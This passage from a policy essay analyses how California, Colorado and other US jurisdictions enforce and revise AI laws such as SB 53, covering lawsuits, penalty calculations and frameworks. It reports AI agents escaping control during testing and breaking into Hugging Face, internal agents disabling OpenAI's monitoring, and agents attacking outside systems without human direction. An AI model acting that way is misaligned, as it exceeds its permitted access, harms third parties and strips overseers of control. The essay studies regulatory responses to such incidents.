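The attorney general, who has the power to sue, may not see such a report either. While drafting the bill, legislators moved incident reporting from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final law says the emergency office "may" pass reports to other agencies but does not require it to.

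Scott Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong. He said he had worked with the governor on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". The need for the governor's signature explains much of the gap, since the property provision disappeared while they were bargaining over the bill.

### California sues under older laws

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in and the testing that led to it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. The state blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem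 every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The suit also shows how little the state knew. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, describes the state's accusation that the company withheld details of the full set of incidents as a central grievance. SB 53 was supposed to give the state early warning of trouble at AI companies, but California learned the number by investigating after an accident that the victim had noticed.

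The two laws named in the complaint's caption are the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The caption does not name SB 53, and a claim for SB 53's own penalties would normally appear there. The penalties that Xinhua lists are also the UCL's.

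The state could still use a violation of SB 53 as one of its grounds, because the UCL's ban on "unlawful" business practices covers violations of other statutes. Some of Bonta's allegations resemble violations of SB 53, such as that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and made misleading statements about safety. But his opening summary of the case never mentions SB 53, even though the suit concerns the best-known loss of control since the law took effect.

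The older law, the UCL, is also easier to use. SB 53 prohibits false statements only if they concern catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, and it excuses those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The UCL isn't limited to those subjects, so a promise about secure testing environments can count as misleading whether or not anyone thinks a catastrophe was possible.

### $2,500 or $1 million

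The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, 400 times less than the maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. But the total depends on how a court counts violations, and the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, can each owe the penalty. The table shows possible totals, using figures from the state's case in the first two rows and a made-up number of people in the last.

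| What the court counts as one violation | Number | Total for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each AI agent in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each Californian who saw a misleading safety claim | 1 million | $5 billion |

The UCL total exceeds SB 53's maximum for a single violation once a court counts more than 200 violations by both companies. A judge is unlikely to order $5 billion, but even a small fraction of that would be far more than SB 53 could yield for a few broken promises.

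The other remedies may matter more than the fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its testing practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. SB 53's fine is too small to stop a developer from profiting by skipping safety tests, but an order to surrender the profit would remove that incentive. It is unclear whether the state can prove which profits came from unsafe testing, since OpenAI earned nothing when its models broke into Hugging Face.

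### Other states and other plaintiffs

Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman personally over ChatGPT five months earlier. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, alleges that the chatbot encouraged suicide, aided mass shooters and addicted children while OpenAI advertised it as safe. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims, none of which depends on a law about AI. They fall under the state's consumer protection act and the general law of negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

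Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. According to Boone, they allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Claims that a company deceived adults and hurt children usually fall under consumer protection law. States can bring these claims without a chatbot law, though the harms alleged are almost exactly those that chatbot laws like California's SB 243 address.

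Private groups have also sued under the UCL. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, ask a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege that several of the companies' agents have attacked or misused outside systems without human direction, and that the developers cannot reliably control their agents. The groups could not have sued for penalties under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek them.

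| Action | Main law | Specific to AI? | Money at stake per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's complaint, February 2026 | SB 53 | Yes | Up to $1 million, if the state sues |
| Florida's suit, June 2026 | Consumer protection, nuisance and injury law | No | Up to $10,000 |
| California's suit, November 2026 | UCL and public nuisance | No | $2,500 for each defendant |
| The nonprofits' suit, November 2026 | UCL | No | None, since they want a court order |

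There has been more conflict over AI-specific laws than these cases suggest. The Criterion AI, citing a February 2026 Reuters report, says Bonta was investigating Elon Musk's company xAI over sexual images that its chatbot Grok made of people without their consent, and had sent a cease-and-desist letter in January. Such images are the main target of deepfake laws. Enforcement of those laws is hard to track because many of them create ordinary crimes, which local prosecutors charge case by case, and few of the cases get attention outside the county.

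xAI has also gone to court against AI laws directly. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, reports that it sued in late 2025 to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, a law that makes developers publish information about their training data. In April 2026 it sued to block Colorado's law on automated decisions. A company has little reason to pay for such a suit if it expects the state to ignore violations, so xAI probably thought that these laws would cost it something. It may equally have worried about what other companies, or private plaintiffs, would do with the information.

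### A law that almost nobody visibly obeyed

New York City has had longer to enforce its law on hiring software, but enforcement has been weak. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants to get a yearly independent bias audit and post a summary of the results. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study, checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit.

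The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. It applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders can't tell an employer that uses no such software from one that ignores the law. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many employers break the law, but it strongly suggests that the public audits reveal little about hiring software in the city.

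SB 53 shares this weakness in its incident reporting, where it matters most. The developer decides whether an incident meets the definition, just as an employer decides whether its software is covered, so a lack of reports can mean either that nothing happened or that the company judged an incident not reportable. SB 53 does better on coverage, since the state can easily work out which few companies it binds.

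### Staff and money

Enforcement budgets are harder to compare than the texts of the laws. SB 53 gave new work to the Office of Emergency Services, the Department of Technology and the attorney general, but charges developers no fee to pay for it. New York's oversight office and Illinois's fees support enforcement more securely, though neither state has had a chance to use them.

Bonta has been building what he calls an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Criterion AI. Its staff size and the share of staff time spent on SB 53 would be better evidence of the state's intentions than its name. One hint is that the OpenAI complaint lists eight lawyers below Bonta, three of them in senior or supervisory posts. That is a serious team for a single case, even if most of them have other work, so California was willing to spend money on AI safety after SB 53 was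 signed, although on a case under older laws.

### Weak laws, or too little time?

SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months by early December 2026, and it binds very few companies. Suppose its main duties apply to eight developers, and each has a 10% chance of committing a provable violation in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A year without a case would then be unsurprising, and might mean that the companies were obeying the law.

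Lack of time does not explain the Hugging Face case, though. Bonta sued about four months after the break-in and less than seven weeks after serving his subpoena on 30 September, so the state could move quickly when it had a law that applied. SB 53 did not obviously require a report of the break-in, and more time would not change that. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, by contrast, the state could still bring a case, and a ruling on whether a developer may reinterpret its own framework would make the law much clearer.

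Prosecutors also have good reasons to prefer an old law even when the new one is good. Judges have interpreted the UCL for decades, but nobody knows how they will read SB 53. Bonta was already relying on general law before SB 53 took effect. He wrote to Congress that AI companies must, like any other business, comply with the state's existing consumer protection, privacy and civil rights laws (California Attorney General, 2025). His choice in November therefore fits a strategy he had already announced, and is weaker evidence against SB 53 than if he had tried the new law and given up.

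On balance, SB 53 has a poor record of detecting accidents, and there is little evidence yet on whether its other requirements will work in practice. The record also contradicts part of the electoral theory, which predicts that politicians will lose interest after the signing. At least one elected official spent considerable effort on AI safety a year later.

### Attorneys general want votes too

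That official had his own reasons to care what voters think. Voters elect most attorneys general, and an attorney general can claim credit more convincingly than a legislator, because a lawsuit carries one person's name. An attorney general also benefits on filing a suit, years before a verdict, while a legislator benefits when the governor signs a bill. Electoral incentives can therefore produce lawsuits even when they have produced a weak law, but they do little to ensure that anyone pursues the suits to the end.

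Florida's case fits this pattern well. Attorney General James Uthmeier announced it as the nation's first state-led suit five months before an election, then featured it in his campaign advertising. Suing Altman by name made for a better headline. Even so, the suit can force OpenAI to hand over documents and defend its conduct in court.

Bonta's case fits an electoral motive less well. He has an eye for publicity, and his office announced the suit in a press release titled *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026). He also opened his investigation in September, and on the day his office served the subpoena he said publicly that it was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026). But he filed the suit on 16 November, thirteen days after Californians had voted for attorney general. An official who cared only about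 that election would have tried to file before it. Bonta may have needed the time to prepare, or been thinking of a later campaign.

Bonta had another reason to act. In 2025 he had helped clear OpenAI's restructuring in return for a binding security agreement that included an internal committee to review each model (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If OpenAI's models later did serious damage, voters and rivals could blame him for approving the deal.

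Republicans pursued OpenAI over the same incident. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a coalition that sent the company a letter telling it to preserve evidence, which Park interprets as preparation for a lawsuit. The coalition had 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The letter requires almost nothing from a state, so it is closer to position-taking than either lawsuit is, unless the states follow it with a case.

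Seven states appoint their attorneys general, which makes it possible to test the electoral motive. If votes drive these cases, appointed attorneys general should join fewer of them, after allowing for party and the size of the office. Alaska's is the only appointed attorney general in Park's list of the coalition. At the national ratio, a group of that size would contain about two, so the difference is far too small to mean anything. A fair comparison would need all the AI cases and letters from several years. It should also record how each case ended, because a suit that an attorney general announces before an election and quietly drops afterwards is much like a symbolic law.

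## Do the laws last, and do they grow stronger or weaker?

A legislature can build on a weak law, leave it alone, or repeal it before anyone has had to comply. Political scientists have studied what happens to laws after they pass less than how bills pass, and mostly for federal laws. Their findings lead to competing predictions about AI laws.

### After the signing

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied why Congress later amends some major laws but not others. They traced the difference partly to political conditions when the law passed, such as whether one party controlled the government, and partly to the law itself, such as its complexity.

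*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell 2010) followed federal domestic programs from 1971 to 2003. The programs were far from permanent, and they were more likely to be cut or abolished when the party makeup of Congress had shifted from that of the Congress that created them.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) argues that a law survives if it gives people something to lose from its repeal, and so a reason to defend it. Congress closed many tax loopholes in 1986 and then spent years opening new ones, because the lobbyists were still there and the general public had little reason to watch. Airline deregulation lasted much better because Congress abolished the agency that had set fares, and new airlines and their customers came to depend on the change.

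These findings support two opposite predictions about symbolic laws. Such a law creates few defenders, so legislators might drop it once the public stops paying attention. But it also creates few enemies, so it might last. If a repeal campaign costs an industry $2 million and has a one-in-four chance of success, it is worthwhile only if the law would cost the industry more than $8 million. The industry would therefore have reason to fight a law that costs it $40 million, but not one that costs it $1 million.

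The second prediction seems more plausible to me for AI, and it means that a law's survival is poor evidence that it works. I expect the laws most at risk to be those that impose large costs before they have gained any supporters.

### Colorado cuts its law before it starts

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 (SB 24-205) required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and the many businesses that use them, to guard against discrimination. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, the legislature delayed the start to 30 June 2026, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026).

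Governor Jared Polis convened a work group in October 2025, with members from consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capital. The group unanimously backed a replacement for the original act in March 2026. The technology industry had pressed hardest for changes. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation in which many in the industry worried that the original act would make technology companies avoid Colorado.

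xAI added to the pressure by suing in April, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Attorney General Phil Weiser also confirmed that he would not enforce the original act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, about six weeks before the 2024 act would have taken effect, so the earlier act never bound anyone.

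Colorado's new AI law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also moves away from broad governance programs and impact assessments, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). It instead requires companies to tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, explain a bad outcome, correct wrong data and offer a human review.

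The 2024 act, for example, would have required a landlord to look for discrimination in tenant-screening software before relying on it. Under the new law, a tenant whom the software rejects learns about it and can ask a person to review the decision. That helps a tenant whose file contains a mistake, but it does much less for a group of tenants whom the software scores unfairly on correct data, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

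Colorado's narrower replacement for its AI Act is stricter in some respects. It removes conditional exemptions that some federally regulated companies had, and Holland & Knight (2026) note that it voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the software. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that many likely users are still exempt and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

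Berry, Burden and Howell's finding about party change cannot explain this. Polis was governor throughout, and Senator Robert Rodriguez, the main architect of the 2024 act, spent the spring of 2026 reviewing the draft that would replace it. Patashnik's account fits better. The businesses that would have had to pay were organized, while the people the act would have protected had no benefit to miss because it kept being delayed.

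Colorado's experience also counts against a simple version of the electoral theory. If the 2024 act had been symbolic, companies would have had little reason to spend two years fighting it. But the politicians who passed it got credit in 2024, and few voters noticed when they undid most of the act.

### Election deepfakes and the First Amendment

California passed two laws on deceptive election content in September 2024, weeks before a presidential election. AB 2655 would have required large online platforms to block deceptive fakes of candidates. AB 2839 let people sue those who posted or reposted prohibited deepfakes, and required labels even on satire. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, challenged both laws. Musk's X, the video platform Rumble and the satirical site Babylon Bee joined the litigation.

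Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, so it had almost no effect in the election it was written for. In August 2025 he struck down AB 2655 because Section 230, a federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Later that month he struck down AB 2839 for violating the First Amendment (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025).

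California appealed on 19 September 2025. The state filed its opening brief on 12 January 2026 and the plaintiffs answered on 11 March, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers. The briefs concern AB 2655. The plaintiffs argue that Section 230 overrides it and that, even if it didn't, the law discriminates by political content. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

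The case resembles Fox and Stephenson's model of posturing, in which politicians can act boldly because a court will limit the damage. Section 230 was 28 years old when the bill passed, so legislators could have foreseen the problem. Spoto (2025), in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, reports that Newsom responded to Kohls's video by posting that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". He announced his position before he got the law, which looks like position-taking. But legislators who were sincerely alarmed by a fake video of a candidate would also have hurried to act before November, and the state has kept defending AB 2655 long after the headlines faded.

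The ruling threatens other laws on political speech more than it threatens laws on sexual deepfakes or frontier models. CAID suggests that Colorado's deepfake laws succeeded because they target specific harmful uses and attract support from both parties. Frontier safety laws require companies to publish documents, so a developer could argue that the state is compelling it to speak, but that is a different argument from the one Kohls won.

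### Pressure from Washington

Federal preemption could end many state AI laws at once. In 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws that Republican senators had proposed as part of a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Department of Commerce to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The typical state has several hundred million dollars at stake.

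A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, and Congress has passed very little on AI. The threat to broadband money can frighten legislators without a court ruling, but only if they believe it.

The order's clearest effect has been in Colorado. EPIC calls the 2024 act a prime target for the administration, and Holland & Knight say its replacement followed months of legal and political pressure. It is impossible to say how much the order contributed, since the industry had won a delay of the act four months before Trump signed the order. Elsewhere, Brennen suggests that the order influenced which laws states passed more than how many, because it spared laws on child safety and data centers, and states were working on both. In July he still thought it was unclear how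 the administration would respond to new state laws. SB 53, the most prominent frontier safety law, was still in force in December.

Trump's position has also become less consistent. According to Brennen, the administration opposes state regulation of frontier models but has restricted or delayed the release of some of these models on national security grounds.

Congress could preempt state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would do so for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also write existing federal programs into law, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3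 years*.

A three-year federal ban could weaken state AI laws even after it ended, because many of them have barely started. If Congress passed such a ban in March 2027 and it covered frontier safety laws, it would last until March 2030, and Illinois's audits, due to begin in 2028, would start about two years late. Meanwhile, the auditors who were supposed to get business from the law would have found other work, and companies would have had no reason to build compliance teams, so a law that returned in 2030 would have as few defenders as Colorado's had in 2026.

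The November election made it less likely that Congress will preempt state AI laws without offering anything in return, because Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and can block such a bill. Trump can veto a strict federal standard until January 2029, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the veto will push Congress toward light rules. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

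The greatest danger to the stronger state laws would be a deal that pairs a federal standard with preemption of state law. Congress could pass a standard close to SB 53 that overrides Illinois's audit requirement. Members could then claim credit for the first national AI safety law while reducing what companies have to do.

### OpenAI asks for a tougher law

In California, the recent pressure has been to strengthen the law. OpenAI and other technology companies fought SB 1047 in 2024, and OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it. But on 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the state to toughen SB 53.

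OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web reports that OpenAI defined such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

The definition fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly, but it would leave out some other incidents. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable its monitoring. The definition would not have covered this because no third party was involved. A company that asks for a rule modeled on its last accident may be learning from it, but the rule will miss a different kind of accident.

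Critics suspected that the new rules would suit OpenAI. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that monitoring and extra staff could become a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made the same argument a year earlier in a public letter to Newsom, warning that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

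The startups Kimura has in mind fall below SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, so they would not pay unless the state lowered the threshold. The cost could still fall on mid-sized companies just above it. If monitoring cost $50 million a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.1% for one that takes in $50 billion. Kimura accepted that the rules might both protect OpenAI's lead and be necessary.

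The advantage to large firms would probably make the law last longer. Companies that have paid for monitoring will want their rivals to pay too, which gives the law the kind of defender Patashnik says it needs. But those companies may defend only the parts they have already paid for.

OpenAI's wider aim is for states to pass compatible laws that later become the national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development, and he expects the new Congress to provide the opening. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed OpenAI's specific request but found its statement that it had supported SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, noted that some of the companies now asking for rules had been trying to overturn most state AI laws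 less than a year earlier.

The industry has not settled on regulation either. At the end of September, top AI executives met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### California's September laws

OpenAI made its request ten days before California's session ended on 31 August, and legislators did not amend SB 53 in time. But they passed two bills on independent verification, which Newsom signed on 9 September.

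SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system for approving "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with the expertise to assess AI models for safety risks. It sets requirements for their methods and independence and takes effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

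A developer that never hires a verifier breaks neither law. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 the first such AI safety law in the nation but describes its framework as voluntary. WilmerHale counts California as the third state with a law of this kind, after Connecticut and Virginia. By the feature test, SB 813 scores middling on checking, because it improves the verifiers, and weak on duty, because nobody has to use them.

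SB 813 would create a voluntary system, but tech trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. AI safety groups backed the bill, and the organization Fathom sponsored it. The trade associations may have feared that the system would become compulsory once it had enough trained and approved verifiers. The verifiers would also have a commercial reason to lobby for that change.

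Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* followed on 18 September. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the application rules for verification organizations, and until 1 December 2027 to carry out the first of its duties under the auditor law. The order also asked for advice by 16 November on four changes to state law:

- placing verification organizations inside the labs of large frontier developers;
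- independent checks of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must already produce;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- a wider definition of a critical safety incident, to cover the recent losses of control.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that some of these ideas were in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. She attributes his change of mind to public alarm at the summer's cyberattacks. That month a researcher had also resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown.

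The agency published its 85-page answer on 18 November. The table compares its main proposals with the existing law, using the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

| Subject | California law in December 2026 | November proposal |
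|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each developer writes its own framework | The state sets a minimum for all AI companies |
| Outside testing | Voluntary | Required during training, development and deployment |
| Reporting a critical incident | Within 15 days in most cases | Within 48 hours, and for more kinds of incident |
| Shutting models down | No duty | Developers show that they can, and the state can order it in an emergency |
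| Whistleblowers | Employees responsible for safety risks | Contractors and former employees too |
| Using AI to build AI | No specific duty | Disclosure of the computing used, and state power to limit the practice |

The proposals on outside testing, shutdown and the protection of contractors would all restore provisions that the 2024 veto or the bargaining of 2025 removed. The proposals also address a weakness in auditing. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs that hire them. The report suggests that officials could assign auditors to developers instead.

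None of this binds a developer yet. On 1 December, Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that four legislators had drafted bills based on the report, and that Newsom planned another order to help agencies prepare for laws that had not passed. The four probably include McNerney, who has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations, and Senator Josh Becker, who has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development.

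The new legislature meets on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January, so both 2027 deadlines in his order fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who can keep or cancel the order. Becerra called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. As Mayhew would expect, an outgoing governor with presidential ambitions makes the announcement and leaves the work to someone else. But Becerra has now publicly taken the same position, which makes it harder for him to drop the subject quietly.

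### First steps, or laws that follow the news?

Defenders of SB 53 called it a first step, and the state is now preparing to strengthen it. The push began with the break-in rather than the law's own arrangements for improvement, since the first yearly reports under SB 53 are not due until 1 January 2027. This fits the model of the sponsor's choice, in which a strong bill is worth more to the sponsor when voters are more attentive and is easier to pursue when companies support it. Voters became more attentive and companies gave their support between July and September.

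Alarm is not the whole explanation for stronger laws, because Illinois legislators passed their audit requirement in the spring. Pritzker signed it on 6 July, fifteen days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. Brennen already listed Massachusetts among the states considering significant frontier rules that same day. Illinois built on the laws of California and New York, as one would expect if states improve their laws in small steps.

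Newsom also signed stronger laws in areas where no single accident explains the timing. SB 947, which unions sponsored, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers. He had vetoed a bill on the same subject a year earlier. SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits for companion chatbots that minors use. Organized groups had been working on both subjects for years.

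SB 53 made the response to the break-in faster and more precise. It gave reformers a list of reportable incidents, and everyone could see that the best-known loss of control to date was not clearly on it. The fourth item in Newsom's order is a request to fix that list. Independent verification was also a known gap, because the 2025 working group had recommended it and SB 53 left it out. In a state with no law and no report, a frightened public would have had to start by arguing over definitions.

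Events therefore seem to explain when California acted, and earlier laws and reports explain much of what it proposed. Colorado shows that a first law can also lead to a narrower one. The main difference was who had a reason to push for changes. Colorado's act would have imposed costs on thousands of businesses before anyone had benefited, while the frontier laws impose costs on a handful of very rich companies, some of which now want the rules extended to their rivals.

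The bills based on the November report will be a harder test of the first-step view than September's two verification laws, which don't require developers to hire a verifier. Agencies and legislators will work on the bills through 2027, when most legislators are a year or more from an election and the break-in is no longer news. If the audits and the wider incident reports survive that year in roughly their November form, the first-step view will have much better support than it has now.

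## Do the laws change how AI companies behave?

A law's effect on a company is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the law. Outsiders can see only what it did, and the same public record can fit different effects. Suppose a developer ran 10 safety tests on its 2025 model and 14 on its 2026 model. If it would have run 14 anyway because the newer model was more dangerous, SB 53 had no effect. If competition would have cut the number to 8, the law added 6 tests. If the safety staff had planned 20 and the company's lawyers told them to do only what its safety framework promised, the law removed 6.

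### Why the effect is hard to see

Researchers usually address this problem by comparing companies a law covers with similar companies it doesn't, but frontier developers have no good comparison group. As Brookings points out, a company is unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states, so SB 53 works more or less as a national rule. The developers it leaves out are also much smaller than the ones it covers.

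A comparison of the same companies before and after January 2026 has a different problem, because most of them had already published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with a published policy in December 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had agreed to write one, and four more joined later. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), over half of the twelve announced their frameworks in 2025. Some may have been anticipating a law, but the Seoul pledge was enough reason to publish. Several developers also expanded their frameworks during 2025, before the law took effect, adding sections on manipulation or on models with the wrong goals, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes.

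European rules apply to many of the same firms. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* both as its SB 53 framework and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the European Union's code of practice for AI, so people outside the company cannot tell which set of rules prompted which sentence.

The incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use are the most useful evidence, but they are still confidential. The public will see only anonymized yearly summaries of the incidents, starting in 2027. The attorney general will begin publishing similar reports on whistleblowers' disclosures, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Until then, outsiders mostly have to judge the law by the companies' documents.

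### What the companies published

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It kept its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. xAI's framework, dated 30 December, opens with a statement that it complies with SB 53. OpenAI (2026) announced its own legal framework on 28 May, nearly five months after the law took effect, and said that its earlier Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work.

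The law doesn't seem to have led any company without a framework to publish one. A corpus of frameworks compiled by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute still covered twelve developers in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found in July that the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published one. SB 53 may not bind all of these companies, so they aren't necessarily violating it. But if the law hasn't led more companies to publish frameworks, any effect it has had must be in what the frameworks contain.

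Companies commit to less in the frameworks they write to comply with the law than in their voluntary ones. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that Anthropic's compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI wrote that it "may" seek input from outside experts. A law that fines a company for breaking its own framework encourages it to promise little there and to keep its ambitious promises in the voluntary document, which the state can't enforce.

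Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The legal documents do contain commitments. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, although OpenAI decides what is acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic also promise to publish a log of important changes, with reasons, within 30 days. That limit comes from SB 53, and it is one of the few clear signs of the law's influence. Anthropic has since withdrawn the first three versions of its compliance framework from the site that hosted them, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check it.

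### How good are the frameworks?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with methods their peers already use.

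The *AI Safety Index* graded nine companies on evidence collected up to early June 2026. For safety frameworks, its seven reviewers gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. They found that the American companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The panel was not neutral, since one reviewer leads Encode, which sponsored SB 53, but nothing suggests that it graded the companies SB 53 covers more harshly.

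Neither study scored the frameworks against SB 53's own requirements, which are much easier to meet because each company sets its own standards. A developer could score 18% in Stelling and colleagues' study and still fully comply with the law. The scores are therefore better evidence of how little the law requires than of which companies are breaking it.

### Promises made and withdrawn

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions of frameworks from seven developers, line by line. It recorded whether each commitment became stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document, and whether the company's own account of the revision mentioned the change.

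In 2026, five companies made 306 changes to their existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment (see table). The companies also added 173 new commitments. If the additions count as strengthening, that share falls to about 48% of all changes.

| Company | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (voluntary policy) | 56 | 4 | 26 |
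| Google DeepMind | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| xAI | 24 | 10 | 10 |

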